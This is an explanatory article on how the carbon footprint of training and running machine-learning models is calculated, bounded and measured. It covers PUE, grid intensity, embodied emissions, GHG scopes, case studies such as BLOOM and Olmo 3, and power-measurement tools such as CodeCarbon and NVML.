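# The carbon footprint of training and running machine-learning models: how it is calculated, reported and compared

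## What a model's carbon footprint is and how it is calculated

The carbon footprint of a machine-learning model is the greenhouse gas emitted as a result of training and running it. The computers emit almost nothing directly, but power stations that burn coal or gas emit carbon dioxide when they generate electricity for the chips and for the data centre's cooling and power equipment. Manufacturing the chips, the servers and the building's steel and concrete also produces emissions. A footprint adds up the emissions from whichever of these sources the person calculating it chooses to include.

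Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use about 3% in 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data-centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions by then. These totals cover video streaming, storage and office software as well as AI. A single model's footprint is far smaller, and is useful mainly to people who can change it, such as a developer planning a training run or a customer choosing between two models.

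### Terms and units

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, by passing many examples through the model and adjusting the parameters. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and providers commonly bill by the token. Training and inference both consist mostly of repetitive arithmetic, most of which runs on accelerators. These are either graphics processing units (GPUs) or chips designed for machine learning, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

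A watt (W) is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 1,000 Wh, a megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh. An accelerator that draws 1,000 W uses 1 kWh every hour and 24 kWh a day. Google's engineers measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). At that rate, 1 kWh is enough for about 4,170 prompts. All the world's data centres together used 485 TWh in 2025.

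Emissions are measured in grams, kilograms or tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the mass of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as all the greenhouse gases emitted. This unit is needed because supplying electricity releases methane and nitrous oxide as well as carbon dioxide.

### The formula

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set out the calculation for a training run. Multiply the hours of training by the number of processors and by the average power that each one draws, and the product is the energy the machines used. Two more multiplications, one for the building and one for the grid, turn that energy into emissions. Patterson and colleagues stopped there and left manufacturing out. With a term for it, the formula reads:

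$$\text{emissions} = \text{machine energy} \times \text{PUE} \times \text{grid carbon intensity} + \text{share of embodied emissions}$$

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.2 means cooling and power supply add 20% to what the equipment uses. Grid carbon intensity is the CO2e a grid emits for each kilowatt-hour it delivers. Operational emissions come from the electricity, while embodied emissions come from making the hardware and buildings. Only a share of the embodied emissions is attributed to any one model, because the same chips are also used for other work.

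Patterson and colleagues calculated the footprint of a language model trained on eight GPUs for 3.5 days, or 84 hours. Each GPU drew 296 W on average, including its share of the power used by the server's memory, fans and main processor, so the run used 84 × 8 × 0.296, or about 199 kWh. The average American data centre of the time had a PUE of 1.59, which raises the total to 316 kWh. The average American grid emitted 0.429 kg of CO2e per kWh, which gives a footprint of 136 kg of CO2e.

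A hypothetical training run that uses 1,000 accelerators for 1,000 hours, at an average of 1 kW each, consumes 1,000,000 kWh, or 1,000 MWh. At a PUE of 1.2, the data centre uses 1,200 MWh for the job. On a grid that emits 400 g of CO2e per kWh, this produces 480 tonnes of CO2e. Patterson and colleagues put a return flight between San Francisco and New York at 1.2 tonnes per passenger, so the run emits as much as 400 passengers making that trip.

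The 480 tonnes leaves out embodied emissions. According to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most assessments of AI do the same, although embodied emissions can exceed operational ones when heavily used hardware runs on renewable power. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of what language models consume beyond their main training phase, counts both. The researchers measured each GPU's power several times a second, multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2, and applied a carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh. This gave about 0.69 kg of CO2e for every kilowatt-hour a GPU drew. They then added 0.013 kg of embodied emissions per GPU-hour, which would add 13 tonnes to the hypothetical run.

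Using a model after it is trained also causes emissions. Patterson and colleagues include this by multiplying the number of queries by the energy each one uses and adding the result to the energy used in training. The energy used for queries can easily exceed that used in training. They quote an estimate by the chip maker NVIDIA that inference makes up 80–90% of machine-learning work.

### Where the inputs come from

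The formula only involves multiplication, but published results for similar systems differ widely. In *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, a review of the methods, Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) attribute the differences to the choice of boundary (the activities and equipment whose emissions count), measurement method and data. Some inputs are physical measurements, some come from other organisations' publications, and some are choices made by whoever does the calculation.

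| Input | Where it comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and number of accelerators | The job's own records | Measured |
| Average power | Monitoring software or power meters during the run; failing that, an estimate from similar runs or the chip's rating | Measured, or estimated |
| PUE | The data-centre operator; failing that, an industry average | Looked up |
| Grid carbon intensity | Published data for the region and period | Looked up, once someone has chosen which kind of intensity to use |
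| Total embodied emissions | Published life-cycle assessments of similar equipment | Looked up |
| Service life of the hardware, and the model's share of it | An accounting rule | Convention |
| Boundary | A decision by the person calculating | Convention |

Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications*, written for climate and weather researchers, separate the inputs in much the same way. A researcher can log energy during a run, but has to get PUE and grid intensity from outside sources and cannot measure embodied carbon from an individual job. The outside values are often substitutes for missing data. A researcher whose data centre publishes no PUE may use the global average of about 1.57, which would raise the invented run's emissions from 480 tonnes to 628. Embodied totals are even less reliable, because GPU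 makers do not disclose them and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* describes its own figures as rough approximations.

A calculated footprint can change with accounting conventions even when nothing physical changes. In an example from the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, manufacturing a device emits 1,000 kg of CO2e and the device lasts four years, so each hour that a program reserves it adds about 28 g to the program's footprint. Amazon assumes a six-year life for its server racks, which would reduce the hourly figure by a third.

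### The three scopes

Companies report emissions in three categories, or scopes, defined in the *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* of the GHG Protocol, a partnership of businesses, non-governmental organisations and governments. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as a gas turbine beside its data centre. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that it buys. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions along its supply chain and among its customers, including those from manufacturing the servers it buys. Under the Protocol's main corporate standard, companies must report scopes 1 and 2, while scope 3 is optional.

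A training run's emissions can fall under scope 1, 2 or 3, depending on who owns the source. A developer that carries out the invented run in its own data centre, on grid power, reports the 480 tonnes in scope 2. If it rents the accelerators from a cloud company, it reports the 480 tonnes in scope 3 and the cloud company reports them in scope 2. A developer that burns gas in its own generators reports the emissions in scope 1, calculated from those generators' carbon intensity. On-site gas generation is becoming more common, and the IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts (billions of watts) of it may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

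A company that only buys AI services does not own the equipment that runs them. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for such buyers, places their AI emissions in scope 3, category 1, "purchased goods and services". The provider has already reported the same electricity in its own accounts. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, explains that this overlap is deliberate in supply-chain accounting. Because of the overlap, adding together many companies' scope 3 figures does not give a true total.

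### Three purposes and the figure each one needs

People calculate carbon footprints to compare models, to decide where and when to run a job, and to report a company's annual emissions. The basic formula is the same in each case, but the inputs differ, so a figure that suits one purpose can mislead when used for another.

Someone comparing two models needs to know their emissions per answer or per million tokens, for work of similar quality. The Green Software Foundation's specification calculates such a rate by dividing operational plus embodied emissions by a functional unit, which is the unit of useful work. Its *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* names tokens as a unit for language models, inferences for classifiers and a count of arithmetic operations for training. On a grid at 100 g per kWh, the invented run would emit 120 tonnes, a quarter of the emissions of an identical model trained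 on a 400 g grid. Anyone ranking models should therefore apply the same grid intensity to all of them, or compare kilowatt-hours. The Foundation also does not let clean-power certificates or offsets lower a score, because it wants the score to fall only when someone eliminates emissions. For choosing between models or regions, Llopis-Garcia recommends a figure that leaves out training and covers serving electricity, hardware and data-centre construction. The figure for company accounts adds a share of the final training run.

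The choice of where and when to run a job should depend on how much it will increase emissions from power stations. Average intensity, a grid's total emissions divided by its total generation, is a poor measure of this increase because most of the plants it covers would run anyway. Marginal intensity counts only the plants that respond to the extra demand. *CATS* (2026), a simulator that schedules data-centre work to cut emissions, uses marginal rates throughout for this reason. Suppose the 100 g grid is mostly hydroelectric and a gas plant emitting 450 g per kWh meets any additional demand. The invented run would then add 540 tonnes, compared with 120 tonnes calculated from average intensity. If a similar gas plant also responds on the 400 g grid, moving the job from there to the 100 g grid saves nothing, though a calculation using average intensities would show a cut of 360 tonnes. The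 effect of a large permanent load is harder to estimate because it can lead utilities to build new plants. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests that a long-run marginal rate, which reflects that construction, may in theory suit AI data centres better, but few people use such rates and experts dispute how to calculate them.

A company's annual account divides up responsibility for past emissions. For this account, the GHG Protocol calls for two scope 2 figures, one based on the average intensity of the local grid and one on the power contracts the company has signed. If 600 of the invented run's 1,000 hours fall in December and the rest in January, a company with a calendar reporting year reports 288 tonnes in one year and 192 in the next. The Protocol also recommends reporting the emissions of purchased capital goods in full in the year of purchase, so a developer that owns its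 accelerators does not spread their embodied emissions over a service life, as it would when comparing models.

Brander (2021), in *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of*, explains why an annual emissions inventory is not enough to settle a decision. Inventories are attributional, meaning that they allocate emissions to those responsible. Consequential accounting estimates how a decision changes emissions, compared with a baseline of what would otherwise have happened. Brander gives the example of the Scottish whisky industry, which began burning its leftover grain in place of fossil fuel. The distillers' reported emissions fell, but farmers who had fed that grain to livestock bought soy instead, and soy growing drives deforestation. When a reader asked whether full reporting of all three scopes would include this effect, Brander answered that it would not, because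 the change happens outside the company's inventory. Consequential estimates are limited because nobody can observe the baseline.

Brander extends the argument to products, noting that an attributional comparison does not establish that buying one product rather than another will cause fewer emissions. This is a fair objection to treating a per-token rate as a forecast, but it matters less when the difference is in kilowatt-hours, because a model that does the same work with less electricity lowers demand on any grid as long as people do not use it more. Standard-setters have begun to separate the two kinds of accounting. In October 2025, the GHG Protocol opened one public consultation on inventory rules for purchased electricity and another on estimating the emissions avoided by actions in the electricity sector, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The GHG Protocol (2026) summarised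 the responses to the second in July to inform guidance on reporting the effects of actions.

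## Deciding what to count

Anyone calculating a footprint first has to decide what to include, known as its boundary. This choice can change the result more than any measurement error. Published totals for BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built in 2021 and 2022, range from 24.7 to 123.8 tonnes, and almost all of the difference comes from the choice of boundary.

Makers of physical products have rules for what to count. ISO 14044, an international standard for life cycle assessment, lets an assessor leave out a process only if it is small, typically under 1% of the energy or mass involved, and the omission is justified. Product category rules list the stages that every maker of a given kind of product must include. AI models have no such rules, as Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues at Amazon point out in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*. They describe a boundary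 along four dimensions: activity (which work counts), power (which equipment's electricity counts), life cycle (whether making the hardware counts) and geography (the grid's carbon intensity, covered in a later section).

### BLOOM under four boundaries

BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, trained the 176-billion-parameter model on a public computing cluster in France. The final run lasted 118 days and used an average of 384 GPUs. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) calculated each part of BLOOM's emissions separately in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*.

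| What counts | Adds (tonnes CO2e) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Active power of the GPUs in the final run | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Idle power of the servers, plus network, storage and cooling | 14.6 | 39.3 |
| Manufacture of the servers and GPUs | 11.2 | 50.5 |
| The rest of the project's computing, including its hardware and idle power | 73.3 | 123.8 |

Luccioni and colleagues calculated BLOOM's emissions from active power by multiplying 1.08 million GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) by the chip's rated 400 W and the French grid's low 57 g of CO2e per kWh. For idle and shared power, they measured the cluster in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW. The computation itself therefore used only 54.5% of the 200 kW total. Multiplying active power by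 a PUE would have missed much of the rest, because PUE includes idle servers' power in the energy used by computing equipment. With the PUE of 1.2 that they list for the cluster, the estimate for the final run would be about 30 tonnes instead of 39.3.

The 39.3-tonne estimate is probably too high. A GPU's rated 400 W already includes its idle power, so adding idle power counts some electricity twice. The cluster's measured 200 kW, sustained for 118 days, comes to about 568 MWh, or 32 tonnes.

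The 11.2-tonne figure for manufacturing is based on a similar server's published footprint and a low estimate for the GPUs. It excludes network switches and cooling equipment for lack of data.

The 123.8-tonne total also includes everything else that BigScience ran on the cluster. Trial models, the largest with 104 billion parameters, caused 35.8 tonnes of active-power emissions, more than the final run. Evaluating models caused 2.5 tonnes, and benchmarking, data processing and similar jobs caused 3.3. This total is the roughest of the figures. It implies that idle and shared power equalled about a third of active power across the project, whereas the ratio in the final run was 59%. At 59%, the project would have emitted about 141 tonnes.

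The final run's share of the project depends on the measure. It took 31% of the GPU-hours, caused 37% of the active-power emissions (the share people usually quote) and accounts for 41% of the project's 123.8 tonnes. There is also a case against attributing all the experiments' emissions to BLOOM, because BigScience released some of the smaller models for others to use, and those models would then have no training footprint of their own.

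### How much development adds

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, recorded the experiments behind its OLMo language models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) counted 813 development runs that emitted 159 tonnes, compared with 312 tonnes for the final runs and 22 for hardware. Development thus emitted about half as much as final training, so the final runs accounted for about two-thirds of the electricity emissions. This result is often misreported. Bashir and colleagues, for example, give the final runs' share as about 50%. The boundary between development and final runs is also blurred, because about 29 of the 312 tonnes came from six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released.

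At the other extreme is Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai built over nine months. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analysed Kyutai's logs of 3,534 training runs in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*. Final training took less than 4% of the project's GPU time, while design and tuning took 71%. Another 11% went on safety analyses and on ablation studies, in which researchers change or remove one part of a model to see what it contributes. Debugging took 4%. Kyutai's researchers discarded 42% of the runs, but failed runs took only 10% of the GPU time because most were cancelled quickly. Across all these categories, a tenth of the computing went on testing models during training.

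Much of the gap between Moshi and the text models is due to Moshi's novelty. Moshi contains a text model of fairly standard design, for which total computing was 6.5 times that of the final run, compared with about 40 times for the main speech model. Developers of text models can use scaling laws to predict a large model's performance from small ones, which lets them test ideas with less computing. Little such work existed for speech-to-speech models, so Kyutai had to do more of its experiments at full scale.

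López-Rauhut and colleagues add a reason unrelated to the model, which is that Kyutai was a new laboratory. Its logs therefore included exploratory work that an older laboratory would have done under earlier projects. An established developer's ratio looks lower partly because its count starts later.

A project that only replicates an existing model can also use far more energy than its final training run. *Investigating the Performance and Energy Costs of Replicating Band-Split RNN* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a published model that separates the instruments in a piece of music. The project used 24.2 MWh, more than 53 times the energy used to train its best model. The researchers attribute part of this to their own coding errors. But the ratio is also high because the best model took less than half a megawatt-hour to train, so even ordinary debugging would be large by comparison.

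Jacob Morrison, who led the OLMo study, later calculated the footprint of the institute's next model family, Olmo 3, with Noah Smith and Emma Strubell in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. The family has models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, each in one version that follows instructions and one that reasons at length before answering. Building the family emitted about 4,251 tonnes: 647 from final runs, 2,757 from development, 675 from generating synthetic training data and 172 from hardware. Excluding data generation, development took 82% of the GPU-hours.

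The researchers attribute the growth in development to the number of training stages. Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, had the lowest development share, at 68.5%. Every later stage had a share above 91%, because its final run was short and it had its own settings to search through. The researchers also cite Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of the research group Epoch AI, who used the financial disclosures of three large AI companies to estimate that final runs took 10–23% of research computing budgets. That estimate covers whole companies, including abandoned projects, so it supports their finding less directly than the similar percentages suggest.

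The Olmo 3 figures show two more boundary problems. The first is that few footprints include data generation, which emitted slightly more than all the final runs together. Its 675-tonne figure is uncertain because it matches the result of applying the efficiency and grid figures for the institute's Texas cluster, although the work ran on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. The second is that several models share one base. Training the 32-billion-parameter base emitted 503 tonnes, turning it into the instruction-following version added 1.9, and the reasoning version added 33. The instruction-following model's footprint is therefore 1.9 or 505 tonnes, depending on whether the base counts.

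These projects' ratios give very different totals when applied to the invented run. The table assumes development used the same grid and data centre as the final run. Each share is of electricity emissions, except Moshi's, which is of GPU time. BLOOM's share covers only active power, and Olmo 3's leaves out data generation.

| Project | Final training's share | Project total ÷ final training | The invented run's 480 tonnes become |
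|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 66% | 1.5 | 725 |
| BLOOM | 37% | 2.7 | 1,290 |
| Olmo 3 | 19% | 5.3 | 2,530 |
| Moshi | under 4% | over 25 | over 12,000 |

### The eight life stages

*From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works published between 2019 and 2025, divides an AI system's life into eight stages. The reviewers counted how many of the works dealt with each stage in substance, and a work could count towards more than one.

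| Stage | Works (of 61) | In BLOOM's 123.8 tonnes? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing the hardware | 20 | Servers and GPUs only |
| Building the data centre and its cooling and power systems | 25 | No, only their electricity |
| Creating and preparing the dataset | 5 | Processing on the cluster |
| Experimentation | 8 | Yes |
| Final training run | 31 | Yes |
| Adapting the model after training | 0 | Not itemised |
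| Deployment and inference | 36 | No, measured separately |
| Disposing of the hardware | 8 | No |

The count of 25 for data centres overstates coverage, since most of those works only multiply the computers' electricity by an overhead factor and ignore the concrete and steel. The count for adaptation is zero because works included it in training or only mentioned it in passing, and the Olmo 3 accounting appeared after the review's cut-off. The reviewers report that disposal usually causes only a few per cent of hardware's climate impact, though it accounts for a larger share of the toxic waste and lost minerals. Omitting disposal therefore changes a carbon footprint little, but omitting experimentation may leave out most of the total.

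Adaptation is hard to count because much of it happens outside the original developer's control. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open-source developers should track the combined footprint of all models derived from the ones they release. Their example is Meta's Llama 3, which has 146 documented derivatives that each took between 1 and 500 GPU-hours. They estimate that the derivatives together used 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training, but even at 500 GPU-hours each, the 146 would have used only 73,000, under 1% of the original. Reaching half would take about 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. There may well be that many, since most go unreported, but nobody has counted their computing.

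### What developers can report now

Bashir and colleagues propose sorting each dimension of the boundary by what stands in the way of reporting it.

| Dimension | Reportable now | Needs data | Needs consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Final training run | Experiments and data preparation | How to divide a base model's training among those who adapt it |
| Power | Whole system, including idle power and cooling, for the final run | Whole system for all activity | How to divide a cluster's shared power among its users |
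| Life cycle | Hardware manufacture, from public estimates | Manufacture, from the operator's and suppliers' own data | A standard way to calculate it |
| Geography | Local grid's annual average | Hourly figures | Average or marginal intensity; whether power contracts count |

Employees of Amazon, which sells training capacity, wrote this paper, and it is worth reading with that in mind. To fill in the reportable-now column, Amazon's customers need little more than the dashboards of Amazon, Google and Microsoft already show them. Some of the column's requirements are stricter, though. Developers must include idle power, which most published figures omit, and they get no credit for the clean power they buy. They must also list what they leave out and estimate its size.

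The weak point is that developers can postpone counting experiments until they have better data. Bashir and colleagues themselves say that research and development takes 50–96% of a project's energy, far more than ISO 14044 would let anyone exclude. Correcting OLMo's share lowers the bottom of that range to about a third, which is still too much to exclude. A rough multiplier for experiments needs only the GPU-hours of every job, which a cluster's scheduling software normally records. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* recommends such a multiplier as the minimum, and that seems the better requirement.

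Better records won't settle every question about what to count. If every company that uses Llama 3 reports all of the model's training emissions, the same emissions are counted thousands of times, and if none does, they aren't counted at all. Bashir and colleagues list possible conventions, such as having only the original trainer report them, but the field has adopted none. It also hasn't agreed on when training ends. A developer that keeps updating a released model can treat each update as a new model or add the update's emissions to the original's.

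### A boundary statement for the invented run

For the invented run, a statement that follows the reportable-now column and gives a size for the missing experiments could read as follows.

The total for one final training run is 493 tonnes of CO2e. Electricity accounts for 480 tonnes, calculated at the local grid's annual average of 400 g per kWh. Over 1,000 hours, 1,000 accelerators and their share of the servers used 1,000 MWh, and cooling and power supply used another 200 MWh. Manufacturing the servers and accelerators adds 13 tonnes, based on public estimates. The total excludes experiments, failed runs and debugging, which the developer did not log. Ratios from four documented projects suggest that these emitted between 245 and more than 11,500 tonnes. The total also excludes, without an estimate, data preparation, adaptation after training, servers standing idle between jobs, construction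 of the data centre, disposal of the hardware, and all use of the model.

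## Measuring the electricity the machines draw

After choosing a boundary, the next step is to find how much electricity the machines inside it used. The best source is a meter on the servers' power supply. The next best is software that reads the sensors inside the chips, followed by an estimate from the power that similar machines have drawn, and then an estimate from the manufacturer's rated maximum. All four cover only the computing equipment, not the building's overhead. Later steps multiply this figure, so a 20% error here remains a 20% error in the operational footprint.

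### Four ways to get the figure

A meter between the mains and a server records all the electricity the server uses, including what its fans draw and what its power supply loses as heat. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a laboratory meter to a server with four GPUs. The meter's stated error is 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used a basic plug-in meter, a type that can cost under €10, and photographed its display with a camera. A server meter does not measure network switches or storage outside the server, and it cannot separate the electricity used by two jobs running at once.

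Many servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators supervise the machine and can report the whole server's power. Kocher and colleagues note that it usually reports only once every five minutes, which is enough for a steady load.

Software can read the sensors inside accelerators and processors while a job runs. This needs no extra equipment, but it misses components without sensors, chiefly the fans and the power supply. For the accelerator alone, the error is usually within 5%, according to *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023). The error is larger for a whole computer, and Fischer found that one popular tool underestimated electricity use by 20–30%.

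If nobody recorded the power, the energy used can be estimated by multiplying the accelerator-hours by the power per accelerator measured on a similar machine. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, used rack meters to measure the power drawn by a server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The server drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a model that answers questions about images, or 0.99 kW per GPU including its share of the rest of the server's power. The same server drew 4.68 kW when training an image classifier on batches of 512 images, and 6.26 kW with batches of 4,096. Although the larger batches drew more power, they used a quarter of the energy, because training took 5 hours instead of 27. The accuracy of an estimate therefore depends on how closely the measured job matches the one being estimated.

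In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues combined those measurements with published benchmark results from other H100 servers to fit a formula that predicts a server's power from the amount of arithmetic it does. The formula's predictions were off by 11.4% on average, while estimates from rated power were off by 27–37%. Rated power remains common because manufacturers publish it, few developers publish measurements, and nobody can measure a run after it has ended.

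### How software samples the sensors

An NVIDIA GPU passes its incoming current through small resistors on the card. The card measures the voltage across each resistor to calculate the current, then multiplies the current by the supply voltage to get the power. Recent models update this reading about ten times a second. Programs read it through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), either directly or with the command-line program nvidia-smi. AMD has an equivalent library for its GPUs.

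Intel processors have a feature called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), which keeps a running total of the energy the processor has used and, on many servers, a separate total for the memory. A program reads the total at the start and end of a job and subtracts. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that RAPL's processor figures differed by only 0.1–0.6% from those of a server's management controller.

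For a sensor that gives only power, the program takes a reading at regular intervals, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval and adds up the results:

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{T} P_t \, \Delta t$$

*P* is the power at reading *t*, and Δ*t* is the time between readings. If each accelerator in the hypothetical run draws an average of 0.6 kW according to its own sensor, and the software reads the sensor every 15 seconds, each reading adds an average of 0.0025 kWh. Over 1,000 hours, the 240,000 readings add up to 600 kWh per accelerator, or 600 MWh for all 1,000.

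Sampling can produce large errors on short jobs. Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and attached an external meter to those they had in their laboratory. On the A100 and H100, the instantaneous power reading covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so it misses whatever the chip does in the other 75. When the researchers ran each of nine ordinary programs once and used the uncorrected readings, the measured energy was wrong by 39% on average. Repeating each program for at least five seconds, adding short delays between repetitions and discarding readings from the first moments cut the error to about 5%.

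The remaining 5% comes from the resistors, which vary slightly from card to card. NVIDIA's documentation gives the error as 5 W, but Yang and colleagues found that it grows with the power draw, so it can reach 35 W on a 700 W chip. Comparisons on one card are reliable because its error hardly changes, but a small difference between two cards may come only from their resistors. In a run on 1,000 cards, many of these errors should cancel.

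The choice of program also affects the measurements. Kocher and colleagues trained image models, with each pass through the data lasting about 12 seconds, and requested ten readings a second through nvidia-smi. In 39% of the passes, they got ten readings or fewer for the whole pass. Calling NVML directly solved the problem. With either method, totals for full training runs closely matched the meter's, so the missing readings would mainly affect comparisons of short stages.

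Many data-centre GPUs also keep a running energy total, so there is no need to sum power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter because power readings averaged over a second are too coarse for short bursts of work. Most workstation and consumer cards lack it, according to *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026). That paper labels every energy figure with the method that produced it and never counts a failed reading as zero, two practices that anyone who logs energy could adopt.

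### The tracking tools

Several free tools convert a job's electricity use to emissions. They differ mainly in whether they measure that use, predict the job's total or look up the hardware's wattage.

| Tool | How it gets the energy |
|---|---|
| CodeCarbon | Samples GPU and processor sensors throughout the job, every 15 seconds by default, and estimates memory |
| Experiment Impact Tracker | Samples the same sensors throughout; an earlier tool that CodeCarbon has largely replaced |
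| Carbontracker | Measures the first passes through the training data and predicts the total for the run |
| Zeus | Measures a block of code that the programmer marks, using the GPU's energy counter where there is one; can also look for a more efficient power setting |
| ML CO2 Impact (also called the ML Emissions Calculator) | Web form: running time multiplied by a fixed wattage for the chosen hardware |
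| Green Algorithms | Web form: running time multiplied by listed power, adjusted for how busy the processors were, plus memory |

Carbontracker suits researchers who want to know early whether a run is worth finishing, and Zeus suits engineers comparing two versions of the same code. Web forms need no installation and work for jobs that have already ended, but their estimates are only as accurate as the wattage figures they use.

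CodeCarbon's settings can change its result. In "machine" mode it counts all of the computer's GPU, processor and memory use, while in "process" mode it estimates the part due to one program. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), a comparison of AI coding assistants, used process mode, which is reasonable on a shared computer but leaves out power the machine draws for anything else. When CodeCarbon cannot read a sensor, it substitutes half the component's rated power (*The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED*, 2026). One CodeCarbon figure may therefore be based on a measurement and another on an assumption.

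On some machines, measurement tools can read the power draw of only some components. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) reports an audit of the ASUS Ascent GX10, a desktop computer for AI work. The researchers tried seven ways of reading its energy use, and only the GPU's power reading worked. The processor and memory had no supported sensor.

Clusters need a tool that can measure each user's jobs separately. *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model* (2026) describes one, the Compute Energy and Emissions Monitoring Stack. It combines RAPL with readings from each server's management controller, so its figures can include components that have no sensor of their own.

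### How the tools compare with a meter

Fischer ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation with one RTX 4090 GPU and compared energy readings from a wall-socket meter with figures from CodeCarbon and the ML Emissions Calculator. CodeCarbon's figures rose and fell with the meter's but were consistently 20–30% too low. The calculator's errors ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. It used a fixed 300 W for the GPU, which was too high for small models and too low for large ones. The most demanding model made the whole computer draw 534 W. Part of the calculator's error comes from the choice of 300 W, since NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 450 W. Fischer tested only inference, on a single computer.

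Kocher and colleagues found a smaller gap on their H100 server. When they trained image models on one of its four GPUs, CodeCarbon's figure was 10.3% below the meter's. The gap was small partly because two errors nearly cancelled. CodeCarbon left out about 800 W drawn by components without sensors, but the version they tested also estimated memory power at 3 W for every 8 GB, which came to 750 W for the server's 2,000 GB, when the memory drew only 12 W. The shortfall would have been larger on a server with less memory. When they replaced the memory estimate with a baseline measured on the same server, the maximum error fell to 6.6%.

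How much CodeCarbon underestimates electricity use therefore depends on the computer, so adding a standard 25% to every result would be unreliable. A short calibration against a meter or management controller is a better correction, and an administrator has to do it only once for each type of server.

### Common mistakes

The most serious mistake is to treat the accelerators' power as the whole server's. Luo and colleagues measured a server with two GPUs and two large processors while it ran a language model that fixed software bugs.

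| Component | Average power | Share | Where the reading comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 W | 55.9% | NVML |
| Two processors | 333 W | 23.7% | RAPL |
| Memory | 14 W | 1.0% | RAPL |
| Fans, power conversion and other parts | 274 W | 19.5% | Whole-server reading minus the rest |

Luo and colleagues studied one server doing three kinds of work and found that GPU readings alone missed 41–45% of its energy. Adding RAPL readings would still have missed about a fifth, close to the shortfall Fischer found for CodeCarbon. Luo and colleagues had no external meter to confirm the server's total.

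In the hypothetical run, the accelerators' sensors measured 600 MWh, but the servers drew 1,000 MWh. Using the lower figure would cut the calculated emissions from 480 tonnes to 288, although the actual emissions would be the same.

A common way to estimate a server's total energy use is to multiply GPU energy by a fixed factor. The results of Luo and colleagues imply a factor of 1.7 to 1.8, and the 1.74 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* falls in that range. However, *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) tested how well GPU energy predicts the total when several GPUs share a model, and found average errors of 28.5–44.2%. A factor should therefore come from the same type of server doing similar work. Some people also choose a factor that is too low because they overestimate the GPUs' share of the server's power. Boettiger Lab, a Berkeley research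 group that publishes a carbon dashboard for its own language models, assumes a share of 70–85%, while Luo and colleagues measured 55–59%.

Estimating a server's power draw from its rated power can give a figure that is too high or too low. The H100 server that Latif and colleagues metered is rated at 10.2 kW, 29% above the 7.92 kW it drew in training. Its eight GPUs have a combined rating of 5.6 kW, 29% below what the server drew. According to Newkirk and colleagues, Meta uses chip ratings for its Llama models, so the published figures may leave out much of the server's power draw. If the invented run had used servers like the one Latif and colleagues metered, the methods would give the following results.

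| Method | Power per accelerator | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the servers | 1 kW | 1,000 MWh | 480 tonnes |
| Accelerators' own sensors | 0.6 kW | 600 MWh | 288 tonnes |
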